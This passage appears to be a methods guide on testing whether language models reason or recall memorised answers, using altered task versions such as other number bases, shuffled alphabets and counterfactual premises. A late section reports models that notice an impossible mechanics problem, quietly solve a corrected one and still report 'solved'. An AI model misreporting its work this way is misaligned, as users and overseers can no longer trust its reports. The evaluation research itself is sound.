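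A model from another developer is a better choice of solver, though it has probably learned many of the same conventions from similar text. It can help find faults, since any disagreement with the key is worth investigating, but its agreement should not replace the human check.

### The closed-book test

The tests so far check whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, while a closed-book test checks whether it is necessary. The tester removes the supporting text, leaves the question, and measures how often the model is still right. The model may score well on the default version, because memory can help there, but its score on the altered version should fall to chance.

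This test is called a *partial-input baseline* because it withholds part of the question. Researchers learned its value from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right on about 67% of a widely used dataset, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, for example by using words like "nobody" more often in contradictions.

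The classifier needed no memorised facts about the people or scenes in the sentences. A high closed-book score can therefore come from clues in the wording as well as from memory. Those clues may remain in the altered version, so it may still be solvable from its text alone even if its closed-book score is lower than the default version's.

Wu and colleagues chose 81 logic problems in which GPT-4 judged all the premises true and its judgement of whether the conclusion was true matched the correct verdict. On the default versions, GPT-4 could therefore in principle have got every verdict right by judging the conclusion alone. Since models do tend to rely on their view of the conclusion, the default score of 98.8% is poor evidence of logical ability, and the altered versions are more informative.

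In question answering, the usual test is to withhold the documents. Gu and colleagues, citing *From RAG to Memory* (2025), a study of how models retrieve information, report that Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26% F1 on MuSiQue without them. That is far too high for a benchmark that is supposed to depend on reading.

Closed-book scores vary greatly between set-ups. In *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a language model scored 7.5% F1 on MuSiQue without documents and 41.9% with the best retrieval method. On TriviaQA, it scored 18.2% without documents, two-thirds of its best score of 27.3%. A closed-book score from another paper is therefore little use, and the tester has to run the closed-book test on the model in question.

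Chance accuracy depends on the form of the answer. It is 50% in the chess task, where half the openings are legal, and about 17% when the model must place three objects correctly in a room. It is close to zero when the answer is an invented name, and the closed-book scores in SynthWorlds were roughly at that level.

If accuracy on the altered version stays well above chance, something in the question gives the answer away or identifies the original. Changing a name is not always enough. If a text about an invented runner still calls him the greatest sprinter, a model may recognise the real runner. MemoReason softens such descriptions where possible, but keeps some that the text needs.

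A model's accuracy will fall to chance on questions that have no right answer or have the wrong answer in the key, so a fall to chance on the altered version doesn't show that it is solvable.

### Removing only the premise

The next test is to delete only the stated premise. The right answer should now be the default answer, and a capable model should give it. For example, 59 + 37 is 95 in base 11, but 96 once the sentence about the base is deleted.

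If the altered premise doesn't change the answer, a model can ignore the premise and still be right. After Wu and colleagues removed the test cases that used item 0, this was true of 856 of the remaining 969. The output differed between Python and ThonPy in only 113.

Sometimes the model still gives the altered answer after the stated premise is removed, which suggests that other parts of the text also convey it. The base-11 prompt also lists the digits as 0 to 9 and then A, from which a solver can guess the base. In ThonPy, the premise is a paragraph of rules, followed by examples and repeated in the language's name, so all three must be removed.

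The test has no sensible result for some inputs. For example, a sum that contains the digit A has no default answer because it means nothing in base 10. It may still be a good question about base 11, but it can't form a matched pair. The test also doesn't apply to invented worlds, where no single sentence states the premise, so they need the closed-book test instead.

Getting the default answer back shows that the premise changes the answer, but not that the text determines the new answer, so this test can't replace the written solution.

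### Questions the text cannot answer

Finally, some questions should have no answer in the text, so that the right response is to say that the text doesn't give one. A model that answers them anyway is guessing or drawing on something other than the text, and it may have reached its correct answers to the other questions the same way.

A third of the questions in MemoReason can't be answered from the document, and reviewers checked that it contained no evidence for an answer. The prompt tells the model to reply "Cannot be determined" if the document doesn't settle the matter. Without this instruction, a model that detects a missing fact might still guess because the question seems to require an answer. The instruction should accompany every question, since including it only with unanswerable ones would reveal which they are.

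Tighidet and colleagues' results offer little support for their suggestion that models may be more likely to answer these questions when the names are real because they can fall back on memorised knowledge. On the questions that would require reasoning, four of the nine models did better with invented names and five did worse. Only three of the changes were statistically significant, two improvements and one decline.

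A model that always replied "Cannot be determined" would get every unanswerable question right, so these questions are useful only when mixed with answerable ones. The easiest way to write one is to take an answerable question and delete a line that its written solution cites. If the model still gives the original answer, either the solution didn't need that line or the model got the answer from outside the text.

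## Are the two versions equally hard?

An altered version can have exactly one right answer and still take more work than the default version. A model may then lose points because of the extra work, and the gap between its two scores will overstate how much it relies on memory. The best-documented dispute over such a gap concerns letter-string analogies, which are short puzzles about sequences of letters.

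### The same puzzle under two alphabets

In a typical puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

To alter the puzzle, the tester shuffles the alphabet and prints the new order in the prompt. One shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q. In the altered puzzle, x y l k changes to x y l w, and the task is to change t n j r in the same way. The answer is t n j q, because q comes after r in this order. The letters of the two puzzles have the same positions in their alphabets (i and t are both ninth), so the structure is identical. A solver who moved r forward in the normal alphabet would give the default answer, t n j s.

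The dispute began with Webb, Holyoak and Lu's *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (released in 2022, published in 2023). They gave normal-alphabet puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of problem. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

Hodel and West (2023, revised in 2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen such puzzles online. They tested 121 students on 18 problems each, divided equally among three settings: the original puzzles, puzzles with steps of two letters instead of one, and puzzles with both longer steps and the shuffled alphabet. The students did about equally well in all three. In the last setting, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It did better only on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting,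 which never require finding a letter that isn't already in the puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell found a similar contrast between people and three GPT models in a first study, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). It had 136 participants, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). In their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), 263 people each solved 14 problems. The study used 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and invented alphabets of symbols.

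On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People's scores stayed roughly level from one alphabet to the next, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. This difference shrank on harder puzzles, which add complications such as reversing the second sequence. With three complications, people averaged 26% and the models averaged between 8% and 20%, and the alphabet had little effect on either.

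### The counting objection

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled version tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to count precisely to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list and see that w is one place after k. Language models were known to count badly, so GPT-4 might understand the analogy and still get the letter wrong.

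To test this, they gave shuffled-alphabet puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote a program to look up the letters' positions. In one puzzle, b f z t changes to b f z n, and the task is to change p d i c in the same way. Written as positions in the shuffled alphabet, 6 7 8 9 changes to 6 7 8 10, so 21 22 23 24 becomes 21 22 23 25, or p d i s.

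With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. For comparison, 99 people were given problems with steps of one letter and another 97 were given problems with steps of two, with six problems per person. GPT-4 without code answered 600 problems, but GPT-4 with code answered only 120, because the researchers had to grade its long responses by hand. A score of around 60% on 120 problems would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so there could still be a moderate difference between GPT-4 and people.

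The 2024 comparison also changed more than the use of code. Plain GPT-4 could give only its answer, whereas the version with code could also write out its reasoning. Webb and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in the published version of their reply. Plain GPT-4 scored 21.7%, and the code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement did depend on running code. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it reasoned step by step without code, but it still scored well below people. When asked for the distance between two letters that were at most two places apart in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

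In their fuller study, Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise of the 2024 reply. They argued that a solver needs only the idea of one letter coming after another, and doesn't have to know that b is the sixth letter of the new alphabet. The altered puzzles are meant to test whether a model can apply that idea to a new alphabet. They also pointed out that code helped less with sorting and with replacing an out-of-place letter, and that Webb and colleagues had not tried it on the symbol alphabets.

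### How much each side's evidence establishes

The shuffled-alphabet studies show that the gap is real and that a new alphabet does not make simple puzzles much harder for people. They do not show which part of the altered puzzle causes the models to fail. People can easily find a letter in a printed list, so their scores could stay steady even if the new alphabet adds a step that is hard only for a language model.

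The experiment with code shows that GPT-4 could solve most of these analogies once it had turned the letters into numbers. But besides counting, the code replaces an unfamiliar sequence with a very familiar one, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did this unprompted. That is a fair point about its resourcefulness, but a model that reasons well only about familiar sequences would also improve with this code. The experiment therefore can't separate poor counting from dependence on familiar material.

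The two sides' smaller tests look contradictory but aren't. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could name the next letter in an altered alphabet 100% of the time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. Naming the letter after k only requires finding k and reading on. In the puzzle, the model has to notice for itself that k and w are neighbours, which is closer to the question about distances that GPT-4 nearly always got wrong. (The two groups also used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets.)

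The underlying disagreement is over whether noticing this is part of analogical reasoning or a step that comes before it. More data on GPT-4 would not settle the question, because the answer depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

Lewis and Mitchell have better evidence that counting is not a general explanation. They also altered Webb and colleagues' digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with a missing entry to work out. In the original, the last entry is always the missing one. Lewis and Mitchell either moved the gap to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols. They gave 301 people ten problems each. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

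| | Last entry missing | Random entry missing | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Both models lost 33 points when the missing entry was moved, while people did slightly better. Counting probably doesn't explain the drop, since moving the entry requires no counting along a list. But the drop isn't clear evidence of memory either, because a model can supply a missing last entry by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, whereas it has to go back to fill a gap in the middle. And if the models relied on having seen similar digits, the unfamiliar symbols should also have lowered their scores, but they made hardly any difference.

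### Auxiliary demands

Psychologists have long had the same problem when testing children, who may fail because they misunderstand the question or can't remember its parts. An *auxiliary demand* is a skill that a task requires but is not meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish it from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds reading as an auxiliary demand.

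They measured how much such demands matter by testing the same ability in two ways. In one comparison, a model either wrote the answer to a digit matrix or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives. In another, it either answered a question about which of two sentences was more grammatical or only had to give the grammatical one a higher probability. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

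The more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. The link between model size and this difference was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. A similar pattern appeared within a single model during training, when the easier method revealed abilities earlier.

If the altered version requires an extra skill, a weak model may show a larger gap than a strong one even if both rely on memory equally. This complicates comparisons across generations of models. For example, swapping programming symbols lowered performance much less for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-4o-mini. The newer model may depend less on the symbols' usual meanings, or it may be better at tracking a long list of substitutions.

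A demand can also disappear when a model reasons before answering. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting task with five items, which six models attempted 100 times each. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning effort. On one item, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0 to 100 correct answers out of 100. An objection based on GPT-4's counting is therefore probably much weaker for a current model that reasons first, although counting letters is not quite the same as finding positions in a shuffled alphabet.

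### Longer sums and transposed melodies

Wu and colleagues concede that some of their altered tasks may be harder than the default ones, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 requires an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average.

The number of carries also differs. Suppose a tester uses the same two-digit numerals in bases 9 and 10 and keeps only the sums whose answers differ. Every base-9 sum then has at least one carry, while about one in six of the base-10 sums has none. These sums average 1.39 carries in base 9 and 1.09 in base 10. The tester can correct this by choosing sums with the same number of carries in both bases.

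The two versions of a melody task may not be equally hard. In one such task, the model has to name a particular note of a famous tune, either in its usual key or in another. For example, the third note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" is G in C major and A in D major. A musician who knows the tune as a pattern of intervals can start it from any note, but another might recall the G first and then raise it by a tone, which takes an extra step.

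Wu and colleagues reply that a model could use either strategy, so needing the extra step of transposing may be a sign that it depends on the usual key. That is reasonable, but the size of the gap would then depend on how well the model transposes. If it recalls the right note 90% of the time and transposes correctly 80% of the time, it will score 90% in the usual key and about 72% in the new one. A model with the same memory and perfect transposition would score 90% in both and show no gap.

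### Why two different sets of questions won't do

Matching the two versions takes work, so a tester may skip it and instead write new questions about invented facts, then compare the scores with those on an existing benchmark. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the number-base tests, did this in *CofCA*. They used a language model to rewrite 300 Wikipedia passages with false details and then write 900 new questions that each require two, three or four steps. For comparison, they drew 300 questions from each of three existing benchmarks based on real Wikipedia text.

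GPT-4 gave exactly the expected answer to 69.9% of questions from the existing benchmark HotpotQA and 53.1% of the new two-step questions. The researchers attribute such gaps to memory, possibly from leaked test questions. Tighidet and colleagues criticise this comparison for its mismatched questions.

CofCA's own figures support the criticism. GPT-4 scored 59.7% on the second existing benchmark and 57.3% on the third, so its gap on the two-step questions could be 17, 7 or 4 points, depending on which benchmark is used for comparison. All three existing benchmarks concern real facts, yet GPT-4's scores on them differ by up to 13 points.

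With 300 questions in each set and scores of around 60%, chance alone could shift the difference between their scores by about 8 points either way. A hundred times as many questions would reduce that to less than 1 point, but would not correct for one set being harder than the other. Matched pairs address this because whatever makes a particular question difficult is present in both versions and cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

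Wu, Yang and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, using another 300 HotpotQA passages and only two-step questions. GPT-4 scored 71.4% on the originals, 65.6% after the researchers changed names and other key words, and 63.5% after further paraphrasing. The drop was 8 points, less than half of the 17 in the main comparison. Even 8 points may overstate the effect of memorised knowledge, because the researchers apparently wrote new questions for the altered passages.

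### Human scores on both versions

A direct way to check whether two versions are equally hard is to give both to people. Ideally, each person should attempt some tasks in each version, as in Hodel and West's study, so that a difference between groups of people isn't mistaken for a difference between versions. Nobody should see both versions of the same task, because solving one might help with the other.

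Human scores depend on who is tested. On the simplest puzzles with the normal alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than Webb and colleagues' students. Comparing one group's default score with the other group's altered score would therefore give a misleading gap in human performance between the two versions.

People also need enough time, or the test will measure speed as well as ability. The letter-string studies did not really rule this out, since Webb and colleagues allowed at most ten minutes for the whole experiment. Response times are also worth recording. If people reach the same accuracy on both versions but take three times as long on the altered one, that version requires more work, which a model that has to answer at once cannot do.

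### Removing the extra step, or adding it to a familiar task

Human scores can't show whether a step is hard only for models. The tester can check by giving the model the result of that step and seeing whether the gap between its scores on the two versions closes. For the shuffled alphabet, the tester could provide a table of the letters that come before and after each letter. This would be more informative than code, because the model would still have to solve the puzzle in letters instead of converting it to numbers.

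The default version needs the same kind of table. If only the altered version has one, the tester can't tell whether the table helped with the altered rule in particular or with the task in general. Webb and colleagues' experiment with code used only the shuffled alphabet, so it can't show which.

The aid must also not solve the task itself. With a table of single-digit sums in base 9, the model still has to line up the columns and carry. A tool that runs code can do the whole sum, so the task would no longer test whether the model can add in base 9.

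The opposite approach is to write a third version that includes the extra step but follows a familiar rule. In base 10, 57 + 28 is 85, and in base 12 it is 83, because 7 and 8 make one twelve and three. Adding 5 feet 7 inches to 2 feet 8 inches requires the same carry at twelve and gives 8 feet 3 inches, but many more texts contain sums in feet and inches than in base 12. Suppose a model scores 98% in base 10, 90% in feet and inches and 60% in base 12. Carrying at twelve then seems to account for about 8 points of the 38-point gap, and the unfamiliar base for most of the rest. (The base-12 sums should avoid the two extra digits, which feet and inches don't need.)

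For melodies, the third version can test the step alone by asking which note is a tone above G. Hodel and West's middle setting is a similar control for letter strings, with longer steps but the normal alphabet. It is useful because Webb and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 did worse with steps of two letters. VeRA's control benchmarks, which undergo the same rewriting as AIME, serve the same purpose.

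Adding a third version, a familiar task that requires the same step as the altered one, is usually safer than supplying a table. It leaves the altered version unchanged, whereas a table may reveal more than the tester intended. However, the comparison is only useful if the steps match closely, and some alterations have no familiar equivalent.

### Altering the task in both directions

Another option is to make one altered version harder than the default and another easier. If difficulty explains the gap, the model should do better on the easier version than on the default. If the model depends on the usual conditions, it should do worse on both altered versions than on the default.

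Bases 9 and 11 come close to this design. With the same digits, columns carry more often in base 9 than in base 10, and less often in base 11, yet GPT-4 did far worse in both than in base 10. Extra carries therefore can't be the main reason for both drops. The extra digit in base 11 might explain part of the drop there, but not the drop in base 9. A critic would need a separate explanation for each base, which is less plausible than a single cause.

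A drop in performance is especially good evidence of reliance on memorised knowledge when the altered version is easier than the original. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 made a mistake on the 1×2 chip grid, which has far fewer possibilities to consider than the original grid.

### Whether a human drop excuses a model's drop

Suppose people score 95% on the default version and 80% on the altered one, while a model scores 95% and 60%. Some of the 15-point human drop may come from habit rather than difficulty, because most people have added in base 10 since childhood and may carry at ten without thinking. Subtracting all 15 points from the model's 35-point drop could therefore remove part of what the tester wants to measure. If difficulty affects people and the model alike, it accounts for between 0 and 15 points of the model's drop, which leaves 20 to 35 for the model's dependence on the usual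 conditions.

How much the human drop matters also depends on the claim. It matters a great deal for the claim that models are less flexible than people, but much less for predicting whether a 95% score in base 10 will carry over to other bases, because the model's score falls to 60% however people perform. Wu and colleagues are closer to the second concern and treat human behaviour as largely separate from what they want of a model.

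Hodel and West likewise use human scores only to check that their puzzles are reasonable. They point out that adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, but that nobody would conclude that children can't reason about new problems. Similarly, a model's lower score doesn't prove that it lacks an ability.

When people do very badly on the altered version, a model's low score is weak evidence. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people did well with symbol alphabets on the simplest puzzles, but their accuracy fell sharply on puzzles with one added complication. The simplest puzzles are better for judging the models, because people's scores on them show that an unfamiliar alphabet need not make the task much harder.

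## Did the model accept the premise or return to its usual answer?

A low score on well-matched altered versions doesn't show what went wrong. In the earlier example, 27 + 62 in base 9, the right answer is 100. A model that answers 111 has probably misread the premise, because 111 is the sum in base 8. A model that answers 90 carried at nine in the first column but then wrote a 9, which isn't a digit in base 9, so it accepted the premise but applied it incorrectly.

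The default answer, 89, is harder to interpret. The model may have overlooked the premise, or treated it as a mistake and corrected it. Or it may have accepted the premise but still added in base 10, which is the failure that matched pairs are meant to detect. An accuracy score marks 89 as wrong whatever the cause, so the tester needs other evidence to tell which one occurred.

### The comprehension check

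Wu and colleagues use a *comprehension check*, a simpler question under the same premise, to test whether the model has misread that premise. If f_w is the main task in world w, the check is a task g_w with an input x′ whose right answer differs between the default and altered worlds. The prompts for the main task and the check state the premise in the same words, so a model that passes the check has evidently understood those words.

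In the base-9 check, the model has to give the next whole number. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9 but 29 in base 10. The number after 25 is 26 in both, so a question about 25 can't show that the model has understood the base, though a few such questions will identify a model that carries every time. In the ThonPy check, the model has to give item 4 of "qrstu", which is "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. For a retuned guitar, it has to give the first three notes on each string.

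GPT-4 usually did well on these checks, while the other models did well only on some. Wu and colleagues argue that some gaps, such as a drop from a nearly perfect score to nearly zero, were too large for misreading to matter much, even where the model did badly on the check. But on their addition problems, a model that overlooked the premise every time would also score zero, so even a very large gap can't replace a good result on the check.

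### Asking separately or together

Wu and colleagues usually put the check in a separate prompt, but for some tasks they combined it with the main question. In the drawing task, for example, the model had to draw an object upside down and add a line at the top of the canvas. The line should then end up at the bottom.

A separate check shows that the model can understand the premise, but not that it did so in the reply that went wrong. A joint check covers that reply, but it may change the result by reminding the model of the premise. Joishy and colleagues halved the gap on logic problems just by first asking whether a statement was true in the real world. Moving the check to the end of the prompt doesn't remove this risk, because the model processes the whole prompt before it answers. The tester can avoid it by running the check as a follow-up, after the model has answered.

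Even a joint check covers only part of the reply. In the drawings that Wu and colleagues published, GPT-4 passed the check every time by applying the instruction to the line, but it failed to turn a house and a penguin.

### The check is also a task

A model can fail a comprehension check for reasons unrelated to the premise. Wu and colleagues point out that their ThonPy check requires the model to run a small program, which it might get wrong in any language. Asking the same question under the default premise controls for this. If a model scores 92% on the default check and 90% on the altered one, very few of its failures come from misunderstanding the premise.

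A check can also be too easy. For example, GPT models nearly always answered Lewis and Mitchell's questions about neighbouring letters correctly, while their scores on the puzzles fell. Passing such a check rules out only the simplest kind of misreading.

### Keeping only the items that passed

Models tend to fail the check on harder items, so dropping every item on which the model failed it leaves a set that is easier than the full one.

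Suppose half the altered items are easy and half are hard. A model solves 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, or 65% overall, and it passes the check on 95% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. Even if passing the check has no effect on whether the model solves an item, it will score about 73% on the items it passed, because more of them are easy. If its default score on the full set is 85%, this selection alone shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12.

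*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) selects replies in a similar way. The researchers altered 84 competition maths problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer works. They used a language model to check, from the start of each reply, whether the reasoning reflected the stated conditions. Their preferred score is the accuracy among replies that passed. The table gives their results for four models on the puzzles, in per cent. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

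| Model | Correct, all replies | Judged to have understood | Correct, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 29.5 | 39.8 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 38.0 | 97.4 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini | 39.2 | 62.5 | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 52.8 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

Across all replies, o4-mini did 8 points worse than Qwen3-235B. It did 18 points better among the selected replies, but these included only two-fifths of o4-mini's replies and nearly all of Qwen's.

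The judge also seems to have made mistakes. If the last column pools all the selected replies, about a quarter of o4-mini's correct answers came from replies that the judge said had misunderstood the puzzle. An altered puzzle is hard to solve without understanding it, except by luck. OpenAI doesn't show these models' full reasoning, so the judge may have had too little information.

Testers should report the score on all items first. If they also report a filtered score, they should remove the same items from the default version and compare models only on items that every model passed.

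### The default-answer rate

A model's wrong answers are also evidence of whether it accepted the premise. The *default-answer rate* is the share of wrong answers on altered versions that match the default answer. If a model gets 40 base-9 sums wrong and gives the base-10 sum in 30 of those cases, its rate is 75%.

To interpret the rate, the tester needs to know what it would be by chance. On a multiple-choice question with *k* options, one of them the default answer, a random wrong guess matches the default answer 1 time in *k* − 1, which is 33% for four options and 100% for two. In the chess task, an opening is either legal or not, so every wrong answer is the default answer and the rate carries no information.

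When the model writes its own answer, the chance of it giving the default answer by accident is usually close to zero. An exception is a base-9 sum that carries only in the units column, where the right answer is exactly one more than the default answer. For example, 15 + 26 is 42 in base 9 and 41 in base 10, so a model that adds in base 9 and slips by one may give the default answer. The tester can estimate how often this happens by counting errors of the same size in the other direction. If models answer 41 thirty times and 43 three times, ordinary slips probably explain only about three of the thirty.

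The two versions must also have different answers, which not every benchmark ensures. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K and changes the arithmetic in nine ways, such as making + mean multiply, adding a constant to every result or swapping two digits. On about 20% of its questions, the ordinary answer is still right. In one sample prompt, the digits 1 and 7 are swapped and the question is 11 + 77, which is 88 either way.

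These coincidences raise the scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 40% after seeing eight solved examples of a changed rule. If it got all the questions with such coincidences right, it solved only about a quarter of the others.

### What MatheMagic found

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of one model, Qwen2.5-72B, into "reversion errors", which are correct in ordinary arithmetic, and "novel errors", which are wrong under both ordinary arithmetic and the new rule. With more examples of the new rule, up to 512, the model generally made fewer reversion errors and more novel ones. It had shifted from ordinary arithmetic to attempts to apply the new rule, and accuracy alone would show only part of that change. When the rule swapped two digits or reversed the digits of every number, reversion errors stayed common even after 512 examples.

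However, in this experiment the model had to infer the rule from the examples. A model that can't work out the rule has no better guess than the ordinary answer, so a reversion error doesn't show that it rejected the rule. Qwen2.5-72B scored 82% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, but 51% with 512 examples and no stated rule. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 84% with the stated rule and 87% with the examples. A test of whether models accept a premise should therefore state the premise in the prompt.

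### Why the rate is so low in other benchmarks

MemoReason replaces the names and values in Wikipedia texts, and models hardly ever gave the default answer on the altered versions. Tighidet and colleagues measured how often wrong answers matched the default answer to test whether models recall a stored answer instead of reasoning. On reasoning questions whose answers change, the default answer made up between 1.0% (OLMo-3-7B-Think) and 3.2% (Llama-3.1-8B) of wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in 2.0% of its 325 wrong answers, or six or seven replies. On copying questions, it made up no more than 1.0% of any model's wrong answers.

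The low rate is evidence against simple recall, but this design would likely produce a low rate even in a model that relies heavily on memory. Nothing in a text about Velanthor points to France, so a model has little reason to give the French answer.

ReverseMath, in which models are given a problem's original answer and must find one of its original numbers, also reports low rates, but with different denominators. Zhao and colleagues found that models returned the original answer in 0.2% to 2.9% of all replies, depending on the benchmark. The highest rate was on MATH-500, a selection from the MATH benchmark. Models got about 46% of those reversed problems wrong, so the original answer made up roughly 6% of wrong replies. Among problems that a model solved in the original form but failed when reversed, the original answer accounted for 0.7% to 3.7% of failures.

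A model can return the original answer in ReverseMath without having memorised it, because the number is in the problem. Zhao and colleagues also tested a cruder version that leaves the original question in the text and adds a second one about the missing number. On GSM8K problems, 5.7% of replies to this version gave the original answer, compared with 1.4% after a language model had rewritten the problems to ask only one question. Some models had presumably answered the original question instead of the second one.

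The rate of returning to the usual answer was higher on older benchmarks, for example 2.9% on MATH-500 compared with 0.4% on AIME 2025. The researchers see this as a possible sign of memorisation. It may be, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and there are more ways to get some other wrong number on a harder problem.

Errors often match the default answer when the altered text closely resembles the original and the usual method gives the old answer, as in the environmental-science trap tasks. They rarely match it when the text no longer resembles the original, or when a long calculation can go wrong in many places. The share of errors that match the default answer is useful for comparing models on the same items, but a share of 3% on one benchmark and 50% on another doesn't show that models rely more on memory in the second.

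### Models that restore the familiar problem

A default answer alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the premise or overrode it, but the model's written reasoning sometimes does. In one ReverseMath problem, the model reached the correct answer, −1. It then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, did a new, incorrect calculation, and gave 20, the answer to the original problem.

Jang and colleagues found many cases in which a model rejected the altered premise. One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and worked out the Fibonacci sequence, as in the original puzzle. Another puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated that sentence as a typo. The researchers call this "input distrust". They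 also describe models that keep inventing new interpretations of a plain condition, and models that attend to only part of the instructions.

Reasoning at length often lowered scores. On the puzzles, Qwen3-235B fell from 64.5% without thinking to 38.0% with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% both ways. The judge found that Qwen understood the conditions in 97% of its replies. If that is correct, misreading can't explain most of its failures. Difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because the changes made the puzzles easier.

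A test on altered AIME problems supports this. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 29.6% on the altered problems and 72.8% on the originals. When the researchers cut off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it scored 51.5% on the altered problems and 28.7% on the originals. The altered problems evidently needed less work, and the model did better on them when it had less time to return to the familiar solution. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

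Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with common knowledge, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted it. Training may partly explain this gap. The researchers suggest that developers reward models for agreeing with known facts, which makes a false premise harder to accept.

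This is plausible, but they didn't test it on these models, and some of their questions are doubtful. One states that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asks whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. A model could accept the premise and still reasonably answer no, since the rain might drown the cacti.

### Noticing an impossible problem and solving another

Users would often want a model to correct a false premise. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) studied 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem is sound and the other contains a value or assumption that makes it physically impossible. Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

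In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The other data imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 used it without checking it.

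Three recent Anthropic models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject the flawed version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". AI raters classified the replies, and numerical checks confirmed which problem each answer fitted. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, so a program that read only the structured answer would have missed it.

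A well-made altered task has a possible premise, unlike these examples. But a model that corrects a strange gauge reading without saying so may also replace a strange number base with the usual one. A tester who scores only the final answer will mistake this for an inability to do the task.

The options in the answer form also affect how often models reject flawed problems. Yang and Wang later retested four Anthropic models with a form that replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12 and 9 respectively. But three of the four models solved fewer of the sound problems. Opus 4.8, for example, solved 19, down from 24.

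### Wording a premise as an assumption

If the text merely asserts something unusual, the model has to guess whether the writer meant it. The premise should therefore be clearly an assumption, with clear limits. For the base-9 sum, the prompt could be:

> Assume that every number in this task, including the answer, is in base 9. This is deliberate. Apart from the base, the usual rules of arithmetic apply. What is 27 + 62?

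The default version should be identical except that the base is 10 instead of 9. If only the altered version included a statement that the base was deliberate, the prompts would differ in more than the premise.

"Assume" marks the premise as something to work from rather than a claim to check. The second sentence makes clear that the premise is not a typing error, and the third limits what changes. Without that limit, even a clearly marked assumption can be ambiguous. Yamin and colleagues ask in which country the Eiffel Tower would stand "if Paris were located in Italy", and expect the answer Italy. But a reader might reply that an Italian Paris would never have built the tower. "Assume that Paris, with everything now in it, belongs to Italy" is clearer because it keeps the tower in Paris.

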